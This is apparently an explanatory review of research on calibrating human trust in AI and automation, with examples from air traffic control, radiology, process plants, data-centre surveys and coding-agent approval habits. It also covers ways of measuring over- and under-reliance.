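Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a speed-control system handles 800 jets and 200 turboprops, and gets 760 of the jets and 140 of the turboprops right. Two controllers estimate how often it is right:

| | Jets | Turboprops | All flights |
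|---|---|---|---|
| Actual performance | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Controller 1's estimate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Controller 2's estimate | 80% | 55% | 75% |

Controller 1's estimates match the system's accuracy on average but have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish where the system is more accurate from where it is less accurate. Controller 1 overestimates the system's accuracy by 20 points for turboprops, which account for 60 of the system's 100 errors. Controller 2 underestimates the system's accuracy by 15 points in every category but knows where the system is weaker. Telling both controllers the overall accuracy would help Controller 2 but not Controller 1, whose average estimate is already correct.

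Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a controller may trust a tool's conflict warnings but not the climbs it proposes. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when a storm arrives and recovers when the storm passes. The British controllers who knew their tools' "trust contours" had this kind of trust.

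More trust isn't always better. Suppose a training day raises both controllers' estimates by 10 points. Controller 2 is now only 5 points too low, but Controller 1 believes the system is always right. A trust survey would record the same improvement for both. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies still measure trust with one overall rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with actual capability.

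### What each measure misses

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. The table covers the methods a workplace is most likely to consider.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How far operators say they trust the system | What they do under pressure |
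| Acceptance or override rate | How many outputs they accept or reject | Whether those outputs were right |
| Checking | How often they look up the data behind an output | Whether they had time to check more |
| Gaze | Where they look and for how long | What they conclude from what they see |
| Delegation | Which work they hand to the system | Whether they trust it or just need the help |

Questionnaires are easy to give, but a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with an accuracy of 90%. It is more useful to ask operators how many of the next 100 proposals they expect to be right, separately for each kind of case. Frequent questioning also interrupts the work, as Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*.

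People's general tendency to trust machines is a poor predictor of whether they will misuse them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, while low scorers detected 18.7%. An employer who used such a questionnaire to screen out trusting applicants might reject the people who are better at catching failures.

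Acceptance rates include all the cases where the operator would have done the same thing anyway. Researchers can separate these by asking for the operator's own answer before showing the system's. The switch fraction is then the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the system's answer. For numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

(*B* − *A*) ÷ (*R* − *A*)

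*A* is the operator's first answer, *R* the system's recommendation and *B* the final answer. If a controller first plans to slow a jet to 250 knots, the system recommends 230, and she settles on 240, the weight is 0.5. Averages can mislead here too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that an average of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way, or from someone who adopts 30% of recommendations completely and ignores the rest. Any wrong recommendation the second person adopts takes full effect.

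Operators tend to check an AI's work less as they trust it more, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, but they also check less when they are busy. Gaze tracking needs special equipment and shows only where people look. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, readers' gaze hardly changed even when the AI misled them. Delegation is easier to observe, but the Delft controllers often handed over flights only after solving the difficult part themselves, so the share of flights they delegated overstated what they trusted the machine to do.

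### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

The relationship between what people say about a system and how they use it is strong in some experiments and very weak in others. Love and colleagues describe one experiment in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability didn't match their use of it, and another in which the researchers called such a mismatch a "trust reliance paradox". Reported trust can also fall after an error without a corresponding change in behaviour, as *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found in a review of earlier studies.

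Lee and See explain how this can happen. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

Whether operators rely on automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Gao and Lee in which the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence. Suppose a controller's trust is 0.7 and her self-confidence is 0.8 on the same scale. The difference is −0.1, so she works by hand. Late in a night shift her self-confidence drops to 0.6, the difference becomes +0.1, and she starts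 accepting the system's proposals. In her log, this would look like greater trust in the system, although her trust hadn't changed.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can measure reliance more usefully if they know which outputs were right. Two rates then replace the single acceptance rate:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

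Suppose two operators each receive the same 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 870 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 3.3% | 10% |

Both operators accept 90% of the system's outputs, which is also how often the system is right, so both look well calibrated on average. But operator B accepts right and wrong outputs equally often and would do just as well by rejecting every tenth output without looking at it.

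Signal detection theory expresses the difference in two numbers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this theory to the oversight of AI by treating problematic behaviour as a signal that a person has to detect. Here the signal is a wrong output. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

sensitivity *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

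criterion *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion measures bias, and a higher value means the operator needs more evidence before rejecting an output.

Operator A has an *H* of 70% and an *F* of 3.3%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.36 and a criterion of 0.65. For operator B, *H* and *F* are both 10%, so sensitivity is 0 and the criterion is 1.28. Urging B to be more suspicious would lower the criterion, and B would then reject more of both the correct and incorrect outputs. Only better information or training can raise B's sensitivity.

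If operator A became more suspicious, so that her criterion fell to 0 while her sensitivity stayed the same, she would catch 88 of the 100 wrong outputs instead of 70, but would reject 107 right ones instead of 30. That is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right output. Missing a tumour probably meets that condition easily, but missing a slightly inefficient speed change may not.

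An AI tool can shift people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some working alone and others with an AI tool that was 70% accurate. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to radiologists. But a hospital that measured only accuracy could miss a similar change in the kind of errors its staff make.

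### What the operator would have done alone

Two further measures show whether the system changed the operator's mind, which the two rates don't. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used an approach with these measures. Among cases where the operator was wrong at first and the system was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which she switched to the system's answer. Among cases where she was right at first and the system was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own.

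Suppose operator A writes down her own answer before seeing each output:

| Operator A's first answer | System's output | Cases | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 | Accepts all 850 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switches in 20, keeps her error in 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Keeps her answer in 70, switches in 10 |
| Wrong, same error | Wrong | 20 | Accepts all 20 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and her relative self-reliance is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. She ignored the system in most of the cases where it could have helped her, even though her under-reliance rate was only 3.3%. Of the 30 wrong outputs counted as over-reliance because she accepted them, the system misled her in only 10. She had already made the same mistake in the other 20.

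If operators must give a first answer for every case, they do all the work themselves, which removes much of the reason for having the system. Doing so may also change how carefully they judge its output. This approach therefore suits periodic tests better than everyday monitoring. Most of the existing evidence also comes from novices rather than trained operators (20 of the 22 studies in the review).

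### Why calibration is hard to measure in safety-critical work

All these measures depend on wrong outputs, which good systems rarely produce. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an operator handles 200 a week, she will see about one error every five weeks. Collecting 50 errors would take almost five years, and the developers will probably have updated the system several times by then. If she accepted 15 of the 50, her true rate of over-reliance could still be from about 19% to 44%. Planting errors produces data faster, but people are better at spotting errors when errors are more common.

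Operators may also learn whether an output was right only much later, as in breast screening, or never. When a controller rejects a proposed climb, the aircraft doesn't climb, so nobody finds out what would have happened. A centre can ask experienced controllers to judge such proposals afterwards, but even a few mistakes in their judgements can distort the result. Suppose they recognise all 100 wrong outputs in the example but also mark 5% of the right ones, or 45 outputs, as wrong. Operator A accepts nearly all of those 45, so her measured over-reliance rises from 30% to about 51%. This distortion grows as real errors become rarer.

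Operators' behaviour also changes with their workload. Operator A, who accepts 30% of wrong outputs overall, might accept 10% in quiet hours and 50% in busy ones, if errors are equally common in both. A test on a quiet afternoon would then greatly underestimate the risk. A centre should measure the rates separately for quiet and busy periods, even though this leaves fewer errors in each group.

The operator also has to judge one output at a time, and the system's average accuracy helps little with that. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) sets the highest possible standard, under which a perfectly calibrated person can tell each time whether the AI is right. An operator who could do that would seldom need the system's advice. A more realistic aim is to recognise the kinds of case in which errors are common, as Controller 2 does with turboprops.

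Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that calibration assumes an output is clearly right or wrong and is judged by a fixed standard. They argue that many real decisions don't meet these conditions, because people are still working out their goals and options, and the AI may influence both. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

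Testers can clearly establish whether a clearance keeps two aircraft 5 miles apart, but it is much less clear whether it is the best clearance, since one controller may want to save fuel and another to keep the traffic simple. As in shadow running, testers shouldn't count a choice between two acceptable actions as a mistake, or they will overstate under-reliance.

### A model of trust after successes and failures

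Because operators can't fill in a questionnaire after every output, researchers have tried to predict trust from the system's record. Lee and Moray made an early attempt in the 1990s with people running a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Their equation, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present it, calculates an operator's trust from its previous level and the plant's recent performance and faults.

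Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule. The model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After a success, α increases by *w*<sub>s</sub>. After a failure, β increases by *w*<sub>f</sub>. The starting totals and the two weights differ from person to person, and for most people a failure weighs more than a success. If *w*<sub>s</sub> is 1 and *w*<sub>f</sub> is 3, trust might develop like this:

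| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 10 successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 12 more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

It takes 12 successes to make up for one failure. As the totals grow, each new event matters less and trust settles down. If the system succeeds with probability *r*, trust approaches

*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> ÷ [*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) *w*<sub>f</sub>]

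With the same weights and a system that is right 90% of the time, long-run trust is 0.75. If we read the trust scale as expected accuracy, such a person would keep underestimating the system however much experience she had. For a system that is right 99.9% of the time, long-run trust is 0.997, so the extra weight on failures hardly matters.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had adapted them to use only the drones' performance. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when it used a rating only every 25 trials. It was also less suited to people whose trust swung widely and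 to four who reported almost no trust throughout.

The model predicts ratings well, but that doesn't show it can predict what people do. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to predicting behaviour. In its model, people were more likely to let a delivery robot work by itself when their trust was high. But this model infers trust partly from people's choices, so the link is weaker evidence than a prediction of new choices would be.

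Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, estimate trust from whether people follow advice, and workload from how quickly they respond. They assume that workload doesn't affect whether people follow the advice. Under that assumption, a controller who accepts proposals because she is overloaded would look like one who trusts the system. None of these results would justify using a trust model to decide whether a particular controller can safely supervise a system.

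Guo and Yang's model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the system succeeded. If operators miss some errors, those who miss the most would end up trusting the system most. For example, if an operator notices only one in ten of the errors made by a system that is right 90% of the time, the system will appear to her to be right 99% of the time. With the same weights, her trust would settle at 0.97 instead of 0.75.

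## What changes operators' trust

If operators trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others, a workplace can change what the system shows them, how it solves problems, or how they get to know it. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, but often on students or on crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. These results are only a rough guide to how controllers and radiologists will behave, since they know the work and are accountable for its consequences.

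### Explanations and confidence displays

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowd workers to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Seeing the confidence improved their trust calibration but not their accuracy, probably because the same cases were difficult for both people and the AI. In a smaller follow-up, showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction didn't improve calibration.

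Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of AI explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Crowd workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

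Fluent explanations from language models have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself.

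Experiments with clinicians have found similar results. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. The system marked the suspicious area on the image for some physicians and showed others similar images from earlier patients.

| AI advice | Physicians correct, marked area | Physicians correct, similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

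The marks helped considerably when the advice was correct but didn't help when it was wrong. In a larger experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if it also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The difference of about 2 points wasn't statistically significant, even though some highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

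### Why an explanation can make an error more convincing

An AI system produces an explanation for every answer, including the wrong ones. A heat map over an X-ray always highlights something, and a physician who looks there may find a shadow that seems to fit the AI's answer. A busy operator can also save effort by reading the explanation instead of checking the answer.

The measures from signal detection theory show why this is easy to overlook. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 900 are right. Without explanations, an operator rejects 20% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanations make her more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right from wrong, so her criterion rises while her sensitivity stays the same:

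| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 770 | 843 |

Her overall accuracy rises from 77.0% to 84.3%, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But she also accepts 17 more of the system's errors. If those errors are missed tumours and rejecting a right answer only leads to a second look, the hospital may be worse off with the explanations.

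Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify.

A controller can test very little of the advice "climb to flight level 330 because of crossing traffic." A line on the radar display showing where the two aircraft will pass, and how far apart, lets her compare the prediction with what she sees. But if the system has misjudged how fast the aircraft climbs, the line contains the same mistake, so she also needs some information that doesn't come from the same model.

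The wording of an AI tool's recommendations also affects operators' trust. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants, not all of them professional analysts, sorted security alerts with an AI tool in a simulated operations centre. They accepted recommendations more readily when the tool phrased them assertively, and some mentioned its tone when they justified their decisions. Designers can address this with little effort by reserving firm wording for cases where tests have shown the system to be reliable.

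### Making people think first

A designer can slow the operator down instead of adding information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of doing this: making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates. Taken together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing only a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

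Results from professionals are less clear. In the trial with 70 clinicians described earlier, judging first made no significant difference to average scores.

Forced reflection also takes time, which some operators don't have. A 30-second pause barely delays a radiologist reading a difficult scan, but in the head-on conflict it would use up a third of the controller's 90 seconds. A control centre could reserve the pause for proposals that can wait, or use it in training, where controllers practise forming their own plan before they see the system's.

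### Solutions in a controller's own style

Good controllers often solve the same conflict differently, so a controller may reject a sound proposal just because she would have done something else. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a system's way of solving problems matches the person's own. According to *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*, earlier experiments found that controllers accepted more proposals, agreed with them more and responded faster when the proposals matched their own style.

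Yet controllers rejected matching proposals in 25% of cases, even though these were their own earlier solutions. They may have distrusted anything they believed came from a machine. They may also solve the same conflict differently on different days, in which case a solution they chose before can look wrong later.

The European project MAHALO tested the idea with a learned system. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes two simulator studies with 35 working controllers across two countries. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and trained the system on the recordings. In the main trials, every controller received three kinds of solution: one in their own style, one based on the group's average, and one that the system calculated as optimal. The researchers also varied how much the display showed. The simplest version gave only the proposed direction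 and speed, the next added a diagram of the available options, and the fullest added text.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, reports that matching proposals to a controller's own style, known as conformance, had a statistically significant effect, increasing agreement with the proposals and lowering workload ratings. For the optimal solutions, the distance the system aimed to keep between aircraft was particularly important. A system that treats 5 miles as the limit may route aircraft just over 5 miles apart, while a controller may want a wider margin in case a pilot responds late. A centre could therefore gain much of the agreement by adjusting this distance for everyone, without building a personal model for each controller.

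None of this shows that the controllers trusted the system at the right times. A controller's agreement is useful only if the solution is sound. If she tends to turn aircraft too late, a system that copies her style will also propose late turns. Those turns will seem natural to her, so her approval will not be a real check. Basing the system on a group's average style reduces that risk somewhat.

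CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were open to using the system but less willing to accept every solution, or base decisions on its output, without inspecting it first. A centre should want this caution when the system's role is to advise, although the inspection takes time that the advice was supposed to save.

### What made two agents intelligible to British controllers

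In the British study where controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon, the display showed Falcon's complete plan for every aircraft and marked the relevant traffic. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of its past actions.

Controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow. One said that Falcon showed what was relevant and what it planned to do with every other flight, which was "a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises the paths of several aircraft together, so the reason for turning one of two aircraft may be the path of a third. Its greater openness therefore gave controllers more to read in a job that leaves little time for reading.

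Hawk's simplicity didn't always help either. In one run it kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after a competent controller would have let the aircraft resume its own route. The controllers could see which traffic Hawk treated as relevant but couldn't understand the delay, and they called it "over controlling".

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* concludes that an agent can be transparent and safe but still not earn controllers' trust if its work falls short of their professional standards. Those standards are partly a matter of taste, but they also have a practical purpose, since an unnecessary heading instruction leaves an extra task for whoever takes over the sector. Repeated lapses also had a cumulative effect. One controller described becoming more negative each time the agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

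The findings are preliminary. The controllers only watched, with no traffic of their own to handle, and the paper doesn't report how many took part or measure their trust. The findings can't show whether the markings would help a controller catch errors. But an improved display alone may disappoint, because once controllers could see what the agents were doing, they often judged the agents' actions poor.

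### Trust in colleagues and institutions

Controllers already work with partners whose reasoning they can't see. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) uses observations and interviews from two British operations rooms to describe how they do this with human colleagues. A controller working beside an experienced colleague whose style she knows uses shortcuts and leaves some agreements unspoken, which gets aircraft through faster and saves fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, she works more formally and makes her intentions explicit.

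A controller can work with a stranger because she trusts the institution that trained and licensed him. She starts with that minimum level of trust and adjusts it as she works with him. Controllers also notice how busy a colleague is and wait for a good moment to ask for something.

The operators are similarly careful with tools. They learn where a tool is unreliable, compare it with others, and are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

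An AI agent fits this arrangement badly at first. It has no licence, and neither Hawk nor Falcon passed the trainee examination, so the institution can't yet vouch for it as it does for a new colleague. An update can also change its behaviour overnight, whereas a colleague's style changes slowly. A centre could partly make up for this by publishing each version's examination results and letting controllers practise with that version before they share live traffic with it.

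Procter and Rouncefield warn against leaving all this adjustment to the controller and want displays that help her judge the agent as she works. They also point out that British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. This existing rule would guarantee some regular manual work unless a centre counted supervising an agent towards those hours, in which case a controller could keep her licence while losing practice.

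### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers in Turin and Dublin, examined advice in process control using a simulated formaldehyde plant. It compared two groups of chemical engineering graduate students, 47 in total. Both groups had written procedures on screen. One also had a suggestion box that predicted failures before the alarm sounded, named the cause and gave the exact value to set. Each student dealt with three faults, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes.

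| Result | Group with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Match with the prescribed action | Closer |
| Alarms | Fewer |
| Workload ratings | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |
| Final consequences for the plant | Nearly the same |

The advice made the students faster and the work easier, but it hardly changed how often the plant ended up in a bad state (the last row), which matters most for safety. Abbas and colleagues give these averages on a rescaled chart, so it isn't clear how many seconds the students saved.

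The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness. Its abstract claims an increase, but its results section reports that awareness was "effectively lower" with AI. The lower figure fits the out-of-the-loop experiments, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the score could reflect differences in the questions asked. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which describes the wider experiment, reports that the researchers asked users of the AI what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. They asked the others which alarm was more urgent and why it had sounded.

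One student who followed the written procedures failed to control the plant, yet reported more trust in the AI than another student who had relied on it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first student thought following the AI would have worked better. This is a single case, but it shows that a higher trust rating doesn't necessarily mean an operator relied more on the AI.

The wider experiment involved 92 volunteers in four groups. After each fault, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the procedures had helped:

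| Fault | Screen procedures | Screen procedures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller | 4.23 | 4.26 |
| Nitrogen supply | 4.15 | 3.98 |
| Temperature controller, with many alarms | 3.32 | 3.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The analysis included 21 people per group, which may be too few to detect a modest effect, but there is no sign that users felt much better supported.

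*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain this with observations from the runs. Many participants kept to the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedures. Others tried to follow both. When the two seemed to conflict, they became confused, trusted the AI less and stopped using it. Several didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first, and some who followed them skipped essential steps.

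Most participants were master's students with an hour's training, and experienced operators might have noticed that the two sources usually agreed. But a plant can avoid the problem by showing the suggestion next to the relevant step in the procedure, so that operators have one set of instructions to follow.

### First impressions and recovery after errors

In the security experiment by Malamas and Koutras, people who received misleading recommendations from the tool early on stayed sceptical, kept checking by hand and often overrode it even after it had improved. People whose early experience was good moved towards accepting almost every recommendation. Both habits tended to persist.

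This is plausible, but the paper's design doesn't establish the cause. According to the paper, all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so the timing of the errors can't by itself explain why some became sceptical and others didn't. Perhaps the sceptics were the ones who noticed the early errors. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same errors early or late.

In the trust model from the previous section, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect final trust. With the same starting values and weights, one failure and 22 successes always lead to a trust of 0.80. But if the failure comes first, trust drops from 0.60 to 0.46 before it recovers, whereas a failure after ten successes lowers it only to 0.70. An operator whose trust falls to 0.46 in the first hour may switch the system off and never see the successes that would have restored her trust. So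 first impressions could last even if people weigh the evidence consistently.

There is little evidence on whether operators' behaviour changes in line with the trust they report after an AI error. Only one of the six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* deliberately introduced AI errors. A centre shouldn't assume that controllers who report less trust after an incident have become more careful.

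### Training with failures, and correcting the system

Operators can experience a system's failures in training, before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant using an automatic aid that suggested diagnoses. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. But the training didn't reliably stop people from accepting a wrong one.

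That is a small laboratory study, but the result makes sense. Seeing the aid fail teaches people that it can be wrong, which gives them a reason to check it, but doesn't help them tell whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. Training should therefore use the kinds of cases in which the system fails, since random failures would mainly lower trust in all its diagnoses.

Operators who correct a learning system see its failures every day. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found that this can distort their view of the system. In the first of three experiments, people reviewed a simulated system that located objects in images. Those who corrected its outlines considered it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the system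 learned from their corrections made no difference. Everyone thought the system was getting worse over time, although its accuracy never changed.

The other two experiments used a more subjective task, in which people adjusted the list of words that indicated a text's topic. Correcting the system didn't lower their trust, and they thought it was improving, although its accuracy again stayed the same.

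For control rooms, the first result is more relevant when controllers correct a clear error, such as a turn that leaves aircraft too close. Methods such as DAgger depend on many corrections of this kind, so the controllers who teach a system may underestimate it, and they could pass that view on to colleagues on their watch. Showing them the system's results on a random sample of cases, including those that needed no correction, would give them a fairer picture. Choices between two acceptable routes are closer to the subjective task and may damage trust less.

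### Gradual or immediate introduction

Organisations often raise a system's authority step by step, partly hoping that operators will learn when to trust it. Hardly any research tests this directly. Google's cooling system and the distillation column in Japan both started under close supervision, but neither company ran a comparison site that went straight to automatic control. The Turin, Dublin and MAHALO experiments compared forms of advice over short periods. None of them shows whether operators who start with advice and move to veto a year later judge better when to trust the system than operators who start with veto after the same amount of training.

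A slow start gives operators time to see failures while they can still stop them. But it also gives them months of mostly good results, which may make them complacent just as the system gains authority. Whichever effect is stronger, the safety case for small steps holds, because a cautious start limits the harm from faults that testing missed.

A useful trial would be feasible. Suppose a centre randomly assigns operators to a gradual or an immediate introduction, and after six months gives each operator ten planted errors in a simulator. If one group accepts 50% of the errors and the other 30%, the centre needs about 93 independent errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, it would need about 260 errors per group, or 26 operators, assuming a moderate correlation of 0.2. A large control centre employs that many,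 though it would have to prevent colleagues on the same watch from sharing what they had learned.

### Approval habits among programmers

The largest body of field data comes from outside safety-critical work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve the agent's actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

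Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In control-room terms, these users chose to move from consent towards veto.

That reading is reasonable, but the figures don't show that users' trust became better calibrated. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while a user who has switched approval off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data also don't show how many harmful actions users missed. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so a relaxed attitude is far less dangerous than it would be with aircraft.

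Still, the data show that many people ask for fewer approvals as they gain experience, without any manager deciding that they should. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't capture this habit. Managers of a control room that lets operators choose the level of authority should expect the same drift.

### What data-centre operators say they would allow

From 2022 to 2024, the Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centres, asked whether people would trust a suitably trained AI to make operational decisions in a data centre. The share answering yes fell from 76% to 64% and then to 58%, according to FOSS Force (2024). Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, thought operators had learned that the technology wasn't ready. Uptime did not measure whether respondents used AI.

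The institute then replaced the yes-or-no question with a list of tasks. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, report answers from 630 owners and operators, and Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, from 613:

| Would allow AI to do this | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
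| Predictive maintenance tasks | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The single question had hidden large differences between tasks. Respondents were about five times as willing to let AI analyse alarms as to let it change configurations, where a mistake could shut down a site. Most of the changes between the two years, including the rise from 14% to 16%, are small enough to be due to chance.

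These figures measure only stated trust. The question was hypothetical and asked people to assume that the AI had been adequately trained, but a real operator would need to find out whether it had been. Few organisations had any experience with AI built for data centres, according to the 2026 survey. Some of the 84% who wouldn't allow configuration changes might accept them after a year of good results, as Google's staff accepted automatic cooling, and some of the 71% who would trust AI with alarms might still check every alarm.

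### When people and AI beat the better partner

Better calibrated trust should let people and AI achieve more together than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

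When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its results by 0.54. Unlike decision tasks, tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed a small gain, but there were few such experiments and the gain wasn't statistically significant. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

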